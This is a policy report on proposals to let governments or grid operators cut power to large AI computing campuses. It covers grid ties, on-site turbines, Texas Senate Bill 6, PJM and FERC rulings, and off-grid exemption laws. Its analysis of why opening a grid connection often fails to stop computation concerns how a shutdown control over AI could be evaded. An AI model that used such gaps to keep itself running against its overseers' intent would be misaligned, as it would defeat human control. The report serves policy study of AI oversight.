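# Proposals to require externally triggered power shutdown at large AI computing sites

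## How is a large AI campus powered, and what happens when the grid connection is cut?

An external disconnect is equipment that lets someone other than a site's operator cut the power to its computers. Some lawmakers and writers on AI safety want governments or grid operators to have one for the largest AI data centers, which house the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Their main worry is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Cutting the electricity looks like the simplest remedy because the computers can't run without it. As of December 2026, no enacted law appears to require such a disconnect specifically at campuses that make their own electricity. There are only general powers over grid customers, bills that have not passed, and suggestions in policy papers.

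Utilities already have switches where an AI campus connects to the public grid, so that is the obvious place to cut its power. Whether this stops the computers depends on the site's other power sources. Some AI campuses now have their own power plants, and most of the others keep batteries and generators for outages.

### From the power line to the chip

High-voltage lines carry grid power to a large campus, where transformers in a substation lower the voltage. Breakers, which are switches that can interrupt very large currents, protect each line. The lines, transformers and breakers make up the grid tie. When a breaker opens, by command or automatically, it is said to trip. Behind the tie, banks of smaller breakers called switchgear route power to the individual buildings. On-site generation, which can include turbines, engines, fuel cells or solar panels, usually connects at the switchgear.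 It is also called behind-the-meter power because it reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter.

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the switchgear and the computers keeps the machines running while another source takes over. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main designs. It was published in 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. In a centralized design, one UPS with its battery bank serves 2 to 5 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of equipment. Other operators spread many units of 3 to 4 kilowatts among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The batteries hold enough energy for a short disturbance or, in an outage, for the time the backup generators need to start. A rotary UPS instead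 stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine has started and can drive it.

Cooling equipment also needs power. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and servers shut themselves down if nothing removes that heat. NERC notes that cooling equipment is critical to a data center and sensitive to voltage dips, so operators have to back up pumps and fans along with the computers.

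AI work causes sudden swings in power draw that were rare in older data centers, because thousands of chips start and finish each step of a calculation together. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), cites a training block whose draw rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill, and then changes its output by about half its capacity per minute. Campuses that run on turbines therefore install large batteries to absorb the swings. Some of these batteries store far more energy than a UPS. At a plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, which the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta, the planned batteries can deliver 339 MW for two hours, almost the full output of the 350 MW plant.

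### Grid-supplied, mixed and islanded sites

A large AI campus still typically buys all its power from the utility and keeps an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and backup generators, usually diesel, for outages. Grids in rich countries fail for a few minutes to several hours a year, and with this backup a site can reach the 99.999% availability that many operators aim for.

A mixed site has a grid connection and also routinely runs generators. The best-known example is xAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Spencer and Singh, it started on more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 and scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection arrived. At Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building a campus for OpenAI, turbines allow large training runs to begin before the full grid connection is ready and can serve as backup afterwards.

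Fully islanded sites have no working connection to the grid. A Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, has run on its own turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for years, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview. Much larger ones are coming. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, described an off-grid OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts (GW, thousands of MW) of computing and more than five hundred gas engines, as about to start operating. But in *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's head, Michael Thomas, expected little of that site's power before 2027.

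A site can move from one group to another. Vantage intends to connect to the grid eventually, and Meta's campus in El Paso is planned to run off-grid for five years, after which its power plant may join the local system. The effect of an external disconnect depends on whether the site can power its full computing load without the grid. A campus that can is grid-independent, even if it has a grid connection and uses it every day.

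Estimates of how common such campuses are depend on whether they count operating plants or announced ones. Spencer and Singh used data from Global Energy Monitor, a research institute that tracks power plants worldwide, while Thomas used permits, company filings and satellite images of projects in the United States. Two later figures are second-hand. Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects* reports a mid-year total from Global Energy Monitor, and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports a total from Cleanview.

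| Count of on-site generation for data centers | Date | Area | Running | Under construction | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh | April 2026 | World, gas only | not given | 5.6 GW | over 100 GW |
| Thomas | mid-2026 | United States | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW | about 90 GW |
| Human Progress | mid-2026 | United States | not given | not given | 189 GW |
| Newsroom America | November 2026 | United States, gas only | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | over 115 GW |

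The figures for operating plants are the most reliable. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reported in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June. That puts it at about 4 GW, so 4.9 GW in November is plausible. The jump in construction is harder to accept. Thomas wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, but four times 1.1 GW is 4.4 GW, well short of 15.8 GW. A different counting rule may explain part of the gap, since in June Thomas also listed 7.8 GW at campuses where some building work had begun, even if work on the power plant itself had not.

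Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. The on-site plants now running in the United States could supply less than a tenth of that, and xAI alone owned three quarters of the capacity that Thomas found in operation in mid-2026. The 90 GW of announced on-site capacity that Thomas counted was more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Much of it will never be built. Three quarters of the 50 GW that the IEA tracked by satellite had seen no site work by February 2026, and Thomas estimates that only about 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically reached operation. Spencer and Singh project 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough to power 9 to 20 GW of computing sites after allowing for spare units. Grid-independent campuses are therefore a minority and will probably remain one, but they include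 some of the largest AI sites under development.

### Illustration: opening the tie at two 600 MW campuses

A hypothetical campus needs 600 MW in total for computers and cooling. It has 700 MW of its own gas turbines and a 100 MW grid connection. On an ordinary day, the turbines supply 500 MW and the grid supplies 100 MW.

Now the utility opens the tie, and the campus loses 100 MW of supply. Its batteries fill the gap at once. The turbines have 200 MW in reserve. If all of them are running and can ramp at half their capacity per minute, their output rises at 350 MW per minute and replaces the missing 100 MW in about 17 seconds. The batteries then go back to smoothing the load. The campus still meets all 600 MW of demand, so the cut stops none of the computing.

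This assumes that the turbines keep working and that the site's controls can hold voltage and frequency steady without the grid as a reference, as any campus designed to run independently must. Spencer and Singh estimate that a site powered only by gas turbines needs installed capacity of 1.3 to 1.7 times its load to match the reliability of a grid, because individual turbines are available only 85% to 95% of the time. For a 600 MW load that means 780 to 1,020 MW. The hypothetical campus had 800 MW available while connected to the grid, but has only 700 MW after the cut. Losing three 50 MW turbines on the same day would then force it to switch off some servers. The campus can keep running after the cut, but less reliably, and for how long depends on the gas pipeline, which may deliver for months.

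The second campus also needs 600 MW but takes all of it from the grid, with enough diesel generators to carry the full load. When the tie opens, the UPS batteries take over immediately, and the diesels start and pick up the load within a minute or so. Again no computing stops, but the campus can now run only as long as its fuel lasts. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the campus burns about 42,000 gallons an hour. If its tanks hold enough for 48 hours at full load, a common design figure, they hold some two million gallons. The computers stop after two days unless tanker trucks bring more fuel, and keeping up with demand would take more than a hundred trucks a day.

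Real grid-supplied sites may fall short of this. Thomas points out that an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state, so a company that only trains models can tolerate outages that a company serving customers could not. Such a company might buy less backup power, in which case cutting the grid connection would stop part of its computing within minutes.

### What happened in Virginia

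Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, large numbers of data centers in the local utility's territory suddenly disconnected from the grid without anyone ordering them to.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects lines from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. As after any fault, automatic equipment disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. Each reconnection caused another fault because the short circuit was still there. NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds, each of which reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

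About 1,500 MW of load disappeared from the grid when 60 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power, an incident covered in Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centers' own protection systems made the switch, not utility equipment. NERC traced most of the loss to a setting that counts voltage dips. At many sites, three dips within a minute trigger a transfer to backup power, and the load stays there until someone switches it back by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and did not return for hours.

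When so much demand vanishes, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, while operators switched off equipment that supports voltage. NERC found that neither rose enough to threaten reliability, so claims that power cuts were narrowly avoided go beyond the official review's findings.

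A similar transfer of about 1,500 MW followed on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large as either. At 07:56 a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion Energy, the local utility, suspected that wrongly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Its findings, presented with those of Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, were preliminary, and a formal analysis of the cause was due in September. The protective equipment worked as designed and cleared each fault in two or three cycles of the current, about a twentieth of a second at most. Yet 24 seconds after the line first opened, Dominion recorded that demand had fallen by 2,970 MW as data centers moved to backup power. This raised the voltage, and a little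 over a minute later the high voltage caused demand to fall by another 1,099 MW.

Those two figures add up to more than the official total of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some load had come back between the two waves. *Large Load Risk*, which Henry wrote for the reliability body that covers Texas, gives roughly 3,000 MW, which matches the first wave alone. By PJM's figures, demand across its territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators reduced power plant output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour. PJM saw no significant harm to reliability.

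Grid engineers treat these events as a problem to correct. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites a May 2026 NERC alert warning that such load reductions happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to file its first standards for these loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects rules in 2027 on how much voltage disturbance a data center must withstand without disconnecting.

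The events were a large, unplanned test of whether opening a grid tie would stop an AI system. Grid operators saw 3,800 MW of data center load disappear, but that load had moved to backup systems meant to keep the computers running. The published findings cover only power drawn from the grid, not what the servers were doing, so some machines may have failed. A commentary in Power Magazine remarked that the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data center's own event log. A utility watching only its meters could not have distinguished a campus that had shut down from one working at full power on diesel.

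### The parts of an external disconnect

An external disconnect needs a switch, a signal path, a party that controls the trigger, and a legal duty. Proposals often specify only one or two of these.

The switch is the hardware that stops the current. To stop computation, it has to interrupt every source that can feed the computers, including the turbines and batteries. It may also need a lockout, which prevents anyone from restoring power until an authorized person resets it. The signal path carries the order to the switch. It can be a dedicated line from a control room or a telephone call to a technician on site, and the call works only if the technician obeys. The trigger-holder is the official, regulator, court or grid operator entitled to give the order. The legal duty requires the site's operator to install the equipment, keep it working and comply with the order. This duty is written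 into a license, a permit or the interconnection agreement under which the site joins the grid.

The Virginia data centers had switches that could instantly disconnect them from the grid, and a dip in voltage triggered them. No outside party controlled the switches, and no official had ordered the disconnection. Ordinary grid customers come closer to having an externally triggered shutdown, because the utility controls the breaker that connects them to the grid, and rules such as Texas Senate Bill 6 let a grid operator call for its use in an emergency. On a grid-independent campus, opening a breaker in that position would not cut power to the computers, because the turbines are on the same side of it as they are. An official with the legal right to shut down such a campus, but no switch inside it, would have to rely on the campus operator's staff to turn the power off.

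## What power cut-offs must grid-connected data centers already accept?

Grid operators have long been able to cut off customers. When demand is about to exceed supply, they order firm load shed, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to prevent a wider blackout. A milder measure is curtailment, an ordered or agreed cut in the power a customer draws from the grid. Utilities usually shed load by opening breakers on the local lines that serve homes and shops. A factory or data center connected directly to the high-voltage network is not on those lines, so it often keeps running while homes lose power.

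Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, is the clearest American example of a law requiring large data centers to accept power cut-offs. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of Texas households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla, who heads regulatory affairs at the power company NRG, told the trade publication Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat.

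### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists four aims for the law, including protecting households from outages by making large customers share load shedding. Lawmakers expected many such customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, had forecast 130 to 150 GW of additional load by 2030, compared with peak demand of 86 GW in 2024.

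The Texas law, as enacted, has four provisions that may require a data center to give up grid power. They have different thresholds, which press accounts tend to conflate.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtailment equipment | Customers at transmission voltage that connect after 31 December 2025, whatever their size | Firm load shed | The customer's load comes off the grid |
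| Backup generators | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half their demand | Energy emergency, once ERCOT has used its market reserves | The customer starts its generators or curtails |
| Paid reductions | Customers of 75 MW or more that offer to take part | Anticipated emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The customer curtails until the emergency ends or it can safely return |
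| Sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New customers above 75 MW | Conditions that the state utility commission sets case by case | The customer may have to reduce its load |

The equipment rule comes closest to an external disconnect. Before connecting a transmission-voltage customer, a utility must have a protocol and any necessary equipment in place to curtail that customer during firm load shed. It must also confer with the customer, as far as is feasible, to coordinate the curtailment. The law exempts critical natural gas facilities, which fuel power plants, and industrial customers where an outage would endanger lives on site. A data center would probably struggle to qualify for either exemption.

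The 75 MW threshold applies only to the other provisions, though Utility Dive's account applies it to this rule. Bill Moore, a lawyer at Butler Snow, reads the rule as covering every non-critical customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025 (Moore, 2025, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*). The wording supports that reading. A 30 MW data center that connected at transmission voltage in 2026 therefore needs the equipment, even though a 500 MW campus that did so in 2025 does not.

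The provision on backup generators covers only those that cannot export power to the grid and that can together serve at least 50% of the site's demand. A 200 MW data center with 100 MW of diesel generators has to report them to its utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. If the site had 90 MW of generators, they would fall outside the definition. So would a gas plant next to the data center if it could export surplus power to the grid.

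In an emergency, ERCOT first uses the reserves it can buy on the market, except those that steady the grid's frequency. It may then direct the utility to require these customers either to start their generators or to cut their power use. The law seems to let the customer choose, and most data centers would presumably choose the generators to keep their computers running. But the law does not excuse a site from pollution limits, so a data center whose air permit allows its diesels only a few more hours that year might have to switch off servers instead.

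### Who operates the "kill switch"

Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reported that the law lets the grid operator disconnect data centers remotely, under a provision nicknamed the "kill switch". The law firm Bracewell (2025) wrote that the equipment will let ERCOT curtail a customer's load directly.

Under the statute, ERCOT must ensure that each utility develops a protocol, but the utility deals with the customer. ERCOT owns no breakers. In a shortage, it tells the utilities how many megawatts to shed, and they do the switching from their control rooms. The statute does not require remote operation. A utility could install a breaker that its own staff control, or it could write a protocol that relies on a call to the data center's operators, provided that the load comes off when needed.

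"Kill" is also inaccurate, because the law concerns the load a customer places on the grid and does not require a switch between the customer's own generators and its computers. A data center with full diesel backup would keep computing after the utility disconnected it from the grid, until its fuel ran out.

The trigger limits Texas Senate Bill 6 just as much, because utilities may use this equipment only during firm load shed, when electricity is short. An official who feared that a data center was running a dangerous AI system could not invoke the provision on a day when Texas had plenty of electricity. The law also gives officials no way to keep a site disconnected after the shortage, because its purpose is to get everyone through the shortage and then reconnect them. It does provide a switch, a way to order its use, a party authorized to trigger it and a legal duty, but these apply only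 to the site's grid connection.

### How Texas is applying the law

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has spread the detailed rules over several proceedings. It adopted its main standards for connecting large customers on 18 September 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission softened its March proposal by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power. Neither change concerns disconnection. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the March draft included the law's terms on backup generators. The commission could not remove those terms because the statute makes them compulsory.

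A separate audit has slowed new connections. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state to examine every data center waiting to connect, in a queue that DiGangi puts at 474 GW. News reports called this a pause, but the law firm Pillsbury says the commission has let ERCOT continue processing projects while it verifies their funding, water use and ownership.

The commission has set the strictest cut-off so far in its decisions on data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. In these net metering arrangements, a single meter records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. In late July 2026 the commission ruled on a 260 MW AI data center that Crusoe is developing with Google, the second planned behind the grid connection of the Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. The first, of 265 MW, already had approval on condition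 that it could curtail fully in an emergency.

The developers argued that the second data center should not face the same condition, because the wind farm can produce only 265.5 MW and the first data center's obligation already matched that. ERCOT replied that this would let developers pair a huge computing load with a small generator, and ERCOT would be unable to cut off most of the load.

At full output, the wind farm supplies 265.5 MW of the 525 MW that the two data centers use together, and the grid supplies the other 259.5 MW. If only the first site curtails, the second uses 260 MW of the wind power and leaves 5.5 MW for everyone else. If both curtail, the grid gets all 265.5 MW and no longer has to supply the other 259.5 MW. The commission sided with ERCOT. The law firm White & Case concludes in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* that the size of the paired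 generator does not limit how much power a data center may have to give up.

Under the order, the second data center must be able to take its full load off the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, without payment. Utility Dive reported that this includes "physical breaker disconnection if necessary". ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning when practicable. Crusoe objected that such fast shutdowns can damage servers, but the commission treated that as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a quicker connection. The conditions also bind later owners of the site, and the commission will review the conditions after three to five years.

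Even this order does not require the computers to stop. ERCOT (2026) summarizes two earlier approvals, for the first Goodnight site and for a 760 MW data center beside a gas plant in Freestone County. Both must "reduce their electricity use or switch to backup generation" within 30 minutes. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe-Google campus became Texas’ co-location test case* describes the same choice for the second Goodnight site. The commission needs the wind farm's output to reach the public grid, but the developer may keep the servers running if it can find the power elsewhere on the site.

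ERCOT is also introducing a more voluntary option. Under its new process for studying large connections in batches, customers can agree to let ERCOT curtail their power use when local lines are overloaded, Utility Dive reported. These customers accept a less dependable supply in exchange for a connection.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, tried to build a similar exchange into its rules. RTO Insider, an electricity-market publication, reported that PJM's board had chosen a package under which large customers would either bring their own capacity or accept curtailment at PJM's request. Capacity means power plants or other resources that PJM can count on when demand peaks. A new data center could therefore connect without adding supply, but it would lose power before other customers when supplies ran short.

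In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC found the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) adds that two small pieces survived. The decision took away PJM's main tool for limiting the new demand. Ten days earlier, FERC had also frozen, at least for the moment, an emergency auction through which PJM hoped to buy more power for data centers.

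The objection about state authority follows from how American law divides authority over electricity. FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, while the states regulate sales to final customers. A data center that buys from its local utility is a final customer, so a rule that decides when it loses service intrudes on state authority. Texas avoids most of this problem because its main grid lies within the state, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, and a single legislature could write rules for everyone from the grid operator to the customer. In PJM's area, the October decision leaves state legislatures and utility commissions free to try to order such curtailment, each within its own state.

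The plan would have given developers a reason to build power plants if FERC had approved it. A developer could have avoided being among the first cut off by bringing enough capacity, which did not have to be next to the data center. A new plant a hundred miles away would help PJM balance supply and demand, but it could not power the computers once the site was disconnected from the grid. A developer that has to pay for a plant anyway might still prefer to build it on site, where it can also keep the servers running during an outage. Gas producers noticed this incentive, and Marcellus Drilling News covered the ruling partly because of its implications for gas-fired power in the region.

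### Federal rules on connecting large customers

Federal policy on large connections is unsettled. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider rules that would speed up connections for large customers. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify their existing terms or propose better ones, rather than issuing one national rule. The order cited concerns that large customers were not connecting to the transmission system efficiently, and the need to keep electricity reliable and affordable (FERC 2026). White & Case notes that FERC left open what to do in areas without a regional operator, which include much of the Southeast and the West.

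The grid operators' proposals were public by mid-November. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single year-long review. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Interested parties have 30 days to comment on the proposals, so FERC is unlikely to settle these terms before 2027.

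In December 2025 the federal regulator FERC told PJM to create three new transmission services for data centers located beside power plants, and in June 2026 it accepted some of the terms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes the most relevant service, which lets a data center connect before the utility has finished strengthening the grid if it accepts interruptions until the work is complete. The other two let a customer buy a fixed amount of grid service and cover the rest of its demand from the plant next door. All three suit a campus that can run on its own generation for a while, since an interruption would disrupt it little.

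### The reliability alert and the duty to stay connected

Grid operators want data centers to disconnect when told to, but they are at least as worried about uninstructed disconnections, such as the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts of data center load in Virginia. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It covers computing sites that connect together with their own power plants as well as those that depend on the grid alone. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists sudden drops of this kind and sharp swings in grid use as the reasons for the alert.

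The alert sets out seven "essential actions", but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that these are not mandatory standards and that nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them. The utilities and grid planners that received the alert only had to acknowledge it and answer 33 questions by 3 August. The actions deal with how they model, test and monitor computing loads, and the alert gives no one a new power to switch a data center off.

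Binding standards would change more, and those that NERC must file by the end of 2026 could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them. NERC has also proposed that large computing sites register with it, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. NERC's standards now bind companies that run the grid and its power plants, so they affect a data center only through its utility. Registration would make the company that runs the computers answer directly to NERC. That might eventually offer a legal route for requirements within the site, although nothing in the current proposals points toward an external disconnect.

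Texas has moved faster, and in July 2026 its utility commission approved ERCOT's "ride-through" rules, which require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. ERCOT (2026) warns that sites that disconnect at the slightest disturbance can damage equipment and turn a small fluctuation into a wider problem. A new Texas data center will therefore have to stay connected through a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second, but be ready to disconnect when the operator sheds load. The two duties are compatible, but the same switchgear must be set carefully to meet both.

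The ride-through rules may also allow a data center to be disconnected when there is no power shortage. One commenter in DiGangi (2026), *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reads them as allowing a site that fails to comply to be kept off the grid, though industry groups have disputed whether the regulators have the authority. If that reading holds, a data center could lose its connection because of its electrical behavior, regardless of what its computers are calculating.

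### Québec's blockchain rate and a model clause for cities

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's state-owned utility, has a curtailment rule that depends on what the computers are used for. Its Rate CB applies to "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", chiefly cryptocurrency mining. In a June 2026 tariff filing, Hydro-Québec (2026) defines this as electricity for computers dedicated to the cryptographic calculations that validate blockchain transactions. An AI data center falls outside the definition, even if it uses as much power.

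Hydro-Québec's terms for cryptocurrency miners are more predictable than those in Texas. According to the utility's *Québec’s blockchain industry*, it can call a curtailment period on two hours' notice, for at most 300 hours in a rate year, or about 3.4% of the year. During these periods, customers must reduce their consumption to the demand that Hydro-Québec has authorized, which depends on their contract. New projects of 50 kW or more also need approval from the provincial government before they can sign up for the rate. Miners can accept such terms more easily than most businesses, since stopping a mining computer for an evening loses some income but no customer's work.

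Québec's rule shows that a utility can attach special supply conditions to one type of computing, as any AI-specific disconnect rule would have to do. Enforcement would be harder for AI because the same chips can train models and answer customers' questions, whereas cryptocurrency mining often uses machines that can do little else. A rule that applied only to training very large models would need some way to find out what the chips were doing.

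The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, has proposed a model clause that would let a city curb a data center's electricity supply. The clause has no force until a city adopts it, and a city that does not own the local utility would also need the utility's cooperation or a supporting state law. Cities that own their utilities are better placed. In Texas, for example, Senate Bill 6 bars the state commission from limiting the authority of municipal utilities and electric cooperatives to impose extra service requirements on large customers. A Texas city that owns its utility could therefore try to add a curtailment clause, though it would affect only the utility's supply, not power from an on-site turbine.

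### Why curtailment rules encourage on-site power

A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips has a reason to buy more generators if it can be ordered off the grid within 30 minutes. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, said after the Goodnight decision that sharing a connection with a power plant in Texas "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run the whole load off-grid for a meaningful time, and cautioned that this assumption was untested. White & Case similarly suggest that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to install long-duration batteries or build fully islanded sites. ERCOT has said that truly islanded sites would generally fall outside its connection process, so their developers would generally avoid both the curtailment conditions and the wait to connect.

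At the Goodnight site, two data centers share the wind farm's connection, and 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines are under construction for other parts of the project. The turbines could supply more than enough power for both data centers if the developer linked them, and an order to leave the ERCOT system would not turn the turbines off.

During a shortage, a campus that switches to its own turbines frees as much grid power as one that shuts down, and its computing continues. Grid operators therefore have no reason to object to the switch, and the Texas backup provision treats the two responses as equivalent. But an AI system can keep running on the campus's own power, so every curtailment rule that rewards on-site generation makes cutting the grid connection a less effective way to stop one.

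## Which rules reach a campus that generates its own power?

Nearly every duty to cut power use on demand comes with a grid connection. A utility can set terms because the customer wants its electricity, and the two sides write those terms into the interconnection agreement. A fully islanded campus has no such agreement, and grid operators have no reason to curtail it because it draws nothing from the grid. The local utility also controls no breaker on the site.

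Utility law may not cover a campus that generates its own power. States regulate companies that sell electricity to the public, so a data center company that runs its computers on its own gas turbines is usually not a utility. This is less clear when a separate company owns the turbines and sells their output to the data center. Some states treat even a single sale of that kind as utility service, which can make it unlawful inside an existing utility's territory. At the federal level, a plant that is not connected to the grid and sells only to the data center next door normally falls outside FERC's jurisdiction, and NERC's standards do not cover it either.

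A campus that generates its own power must still obey the air pollution, land use and fire safety laws that apply to any large industrial site. Officials can sometimes close a site under those laws, but only because of its emissions, its effect on neighbors or a hazard in the building.

### Laws that take off-grid suppliers out of utility regulation

The *DATA Act of 2026*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would turn the federal gap into an explicit exemption. Three House members introduced a companion bill in April, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026). The act would create a new kind of supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility". To qualify, a supplier must start up after the act becomes law, serve only new customers' loads, and have no connection to any other electric system, even for backup.

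The bill exempts these suppliers from the whole Federal Power Act and, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", from federal regulation on matters under the jurisdiction of FERC or the Secretary of Energy. It contains no shutdown or emergency power. It would apparently put the suppliers beyond section 202(c) of the Act, which lets the Secretary order power plants to run or connect in an emergency. That would matter little for a shutdown requirement, because Secretaries use the section to keep electricity flowing.

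The exemption is broad enough that if Congress later told FERC or the Department of Energy to require disconnects at AI campuses, it would have to override the exemption in clear terms. Rules from other agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), would probably still apply. State utility law would also still apply, since the bill deals almost entirely with federal regulation. The exception is a clause that would let a supplier build in public rights-of-way, such as the land under streets. Officials reviewing its application could consider only how it would restore the land and plan for storms, so a city could not use the permit for a cable under its street to demand a disconnect.

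The Office of Senator Tom Cotton presents the bill as a way to let data centers and factories build their own electricity systems without raising anyone else's power costs. Fifteen conservative and libertarian organizations have urged the Senate to pass it. They argue that off-grid power offers "permissionless innovation", according to Energy Central's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power*. Supporters who want that would presumably resist a rule requiring a campus to install a shutdown switch controlled by an outside party before it could run.

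New Hampshire has already passed a state version, House Bill 672, which took effect on 1 August 2025. The resulting statute, *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), exempts new off-grid providers from the entire title of state law that governs public utilities. A provider loses the exemption as soon as it connects to the grid for primary or backup supply, or extends across a public road or the state border. The law reserves no shutdown power over exempt providers, but it leaves them subject to all other state laws and specifically names RSA 162-H, which governs the siting of energy facilities. A large off-grid plant may therefore still need a siting certificate.

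West Virginia's House Bill 2014, also passed in 2025, allows small private grids, called microgrids, to power "high-impact data centers" in special districts. The state's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program* describes the process, in which the Secretary of Commerce has to certify each district. Applicants have to show, among other things, that the project will benefit the state's economy and that the district will attract at least two businesses. The law does not appear to include a power to shut a microgrid down. It also stops counties and cities from restricting certified projects through local ordinances, so they can't use zoning to require a disconnect. However, each project needs a named state official's approval, and the legislature could add a disconnect to the requirements for applicants.

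A supplier loses its exemption under both the DATA Act and the New Hampshire law if it connects to the grid, even only for backup. A campus that wants to stay exempt has to buy enough spare generators to run without the grid. Some developers will pay for that, and others will accept utility regulation to have the grid as a backup.

### Approvals that could carry a disconnect condition

Without a law written for the purpose, a disconnect requirement would have to be a condition of some approval the campus needs anyway. The table gives a general reading of American law for each approval that might carry such a condition. A state's statute can change the answer, and no court appears to have ruled on a condition aimed at AI risk in any of these approvals.

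| Approval | Who grants it | When the public body has leverage | Does current law allow a condition aimed at AI risk? | Can officials add it after construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection agreement for a partial or standby grid tie | The utility, under terms that FERC or a state commission oversees | Before the tie goes live, and when the site wants more grid power | Probably not, because terms have to serve reliability, safety or fair cost | Yes, if regulators change the standard terms, but the site can give up the tie |
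| Air permit for turbines | A state or local air agency | Before the turbines go in, and at each expansion | Almost certainly not | Only terms about air pollution, mostly at renewal |
| Gas connection | A pipeline company or gas utility, with FERC or state approval for some new pipes | Before gas flows | Probably not | Rarely |
| Siting certificate | A state siting board, where one exists | Before construction | Possibly, if the statute has a broad public-interest or safety test | Usually only when the owner seeks an amendment |
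| Zoning approval or development agreement | A city or county | When the developer needs rezoning, roads or water | Doubtful in a zoning approval, more plausible in a negotiated agreement | Rarely without the owner's consent |
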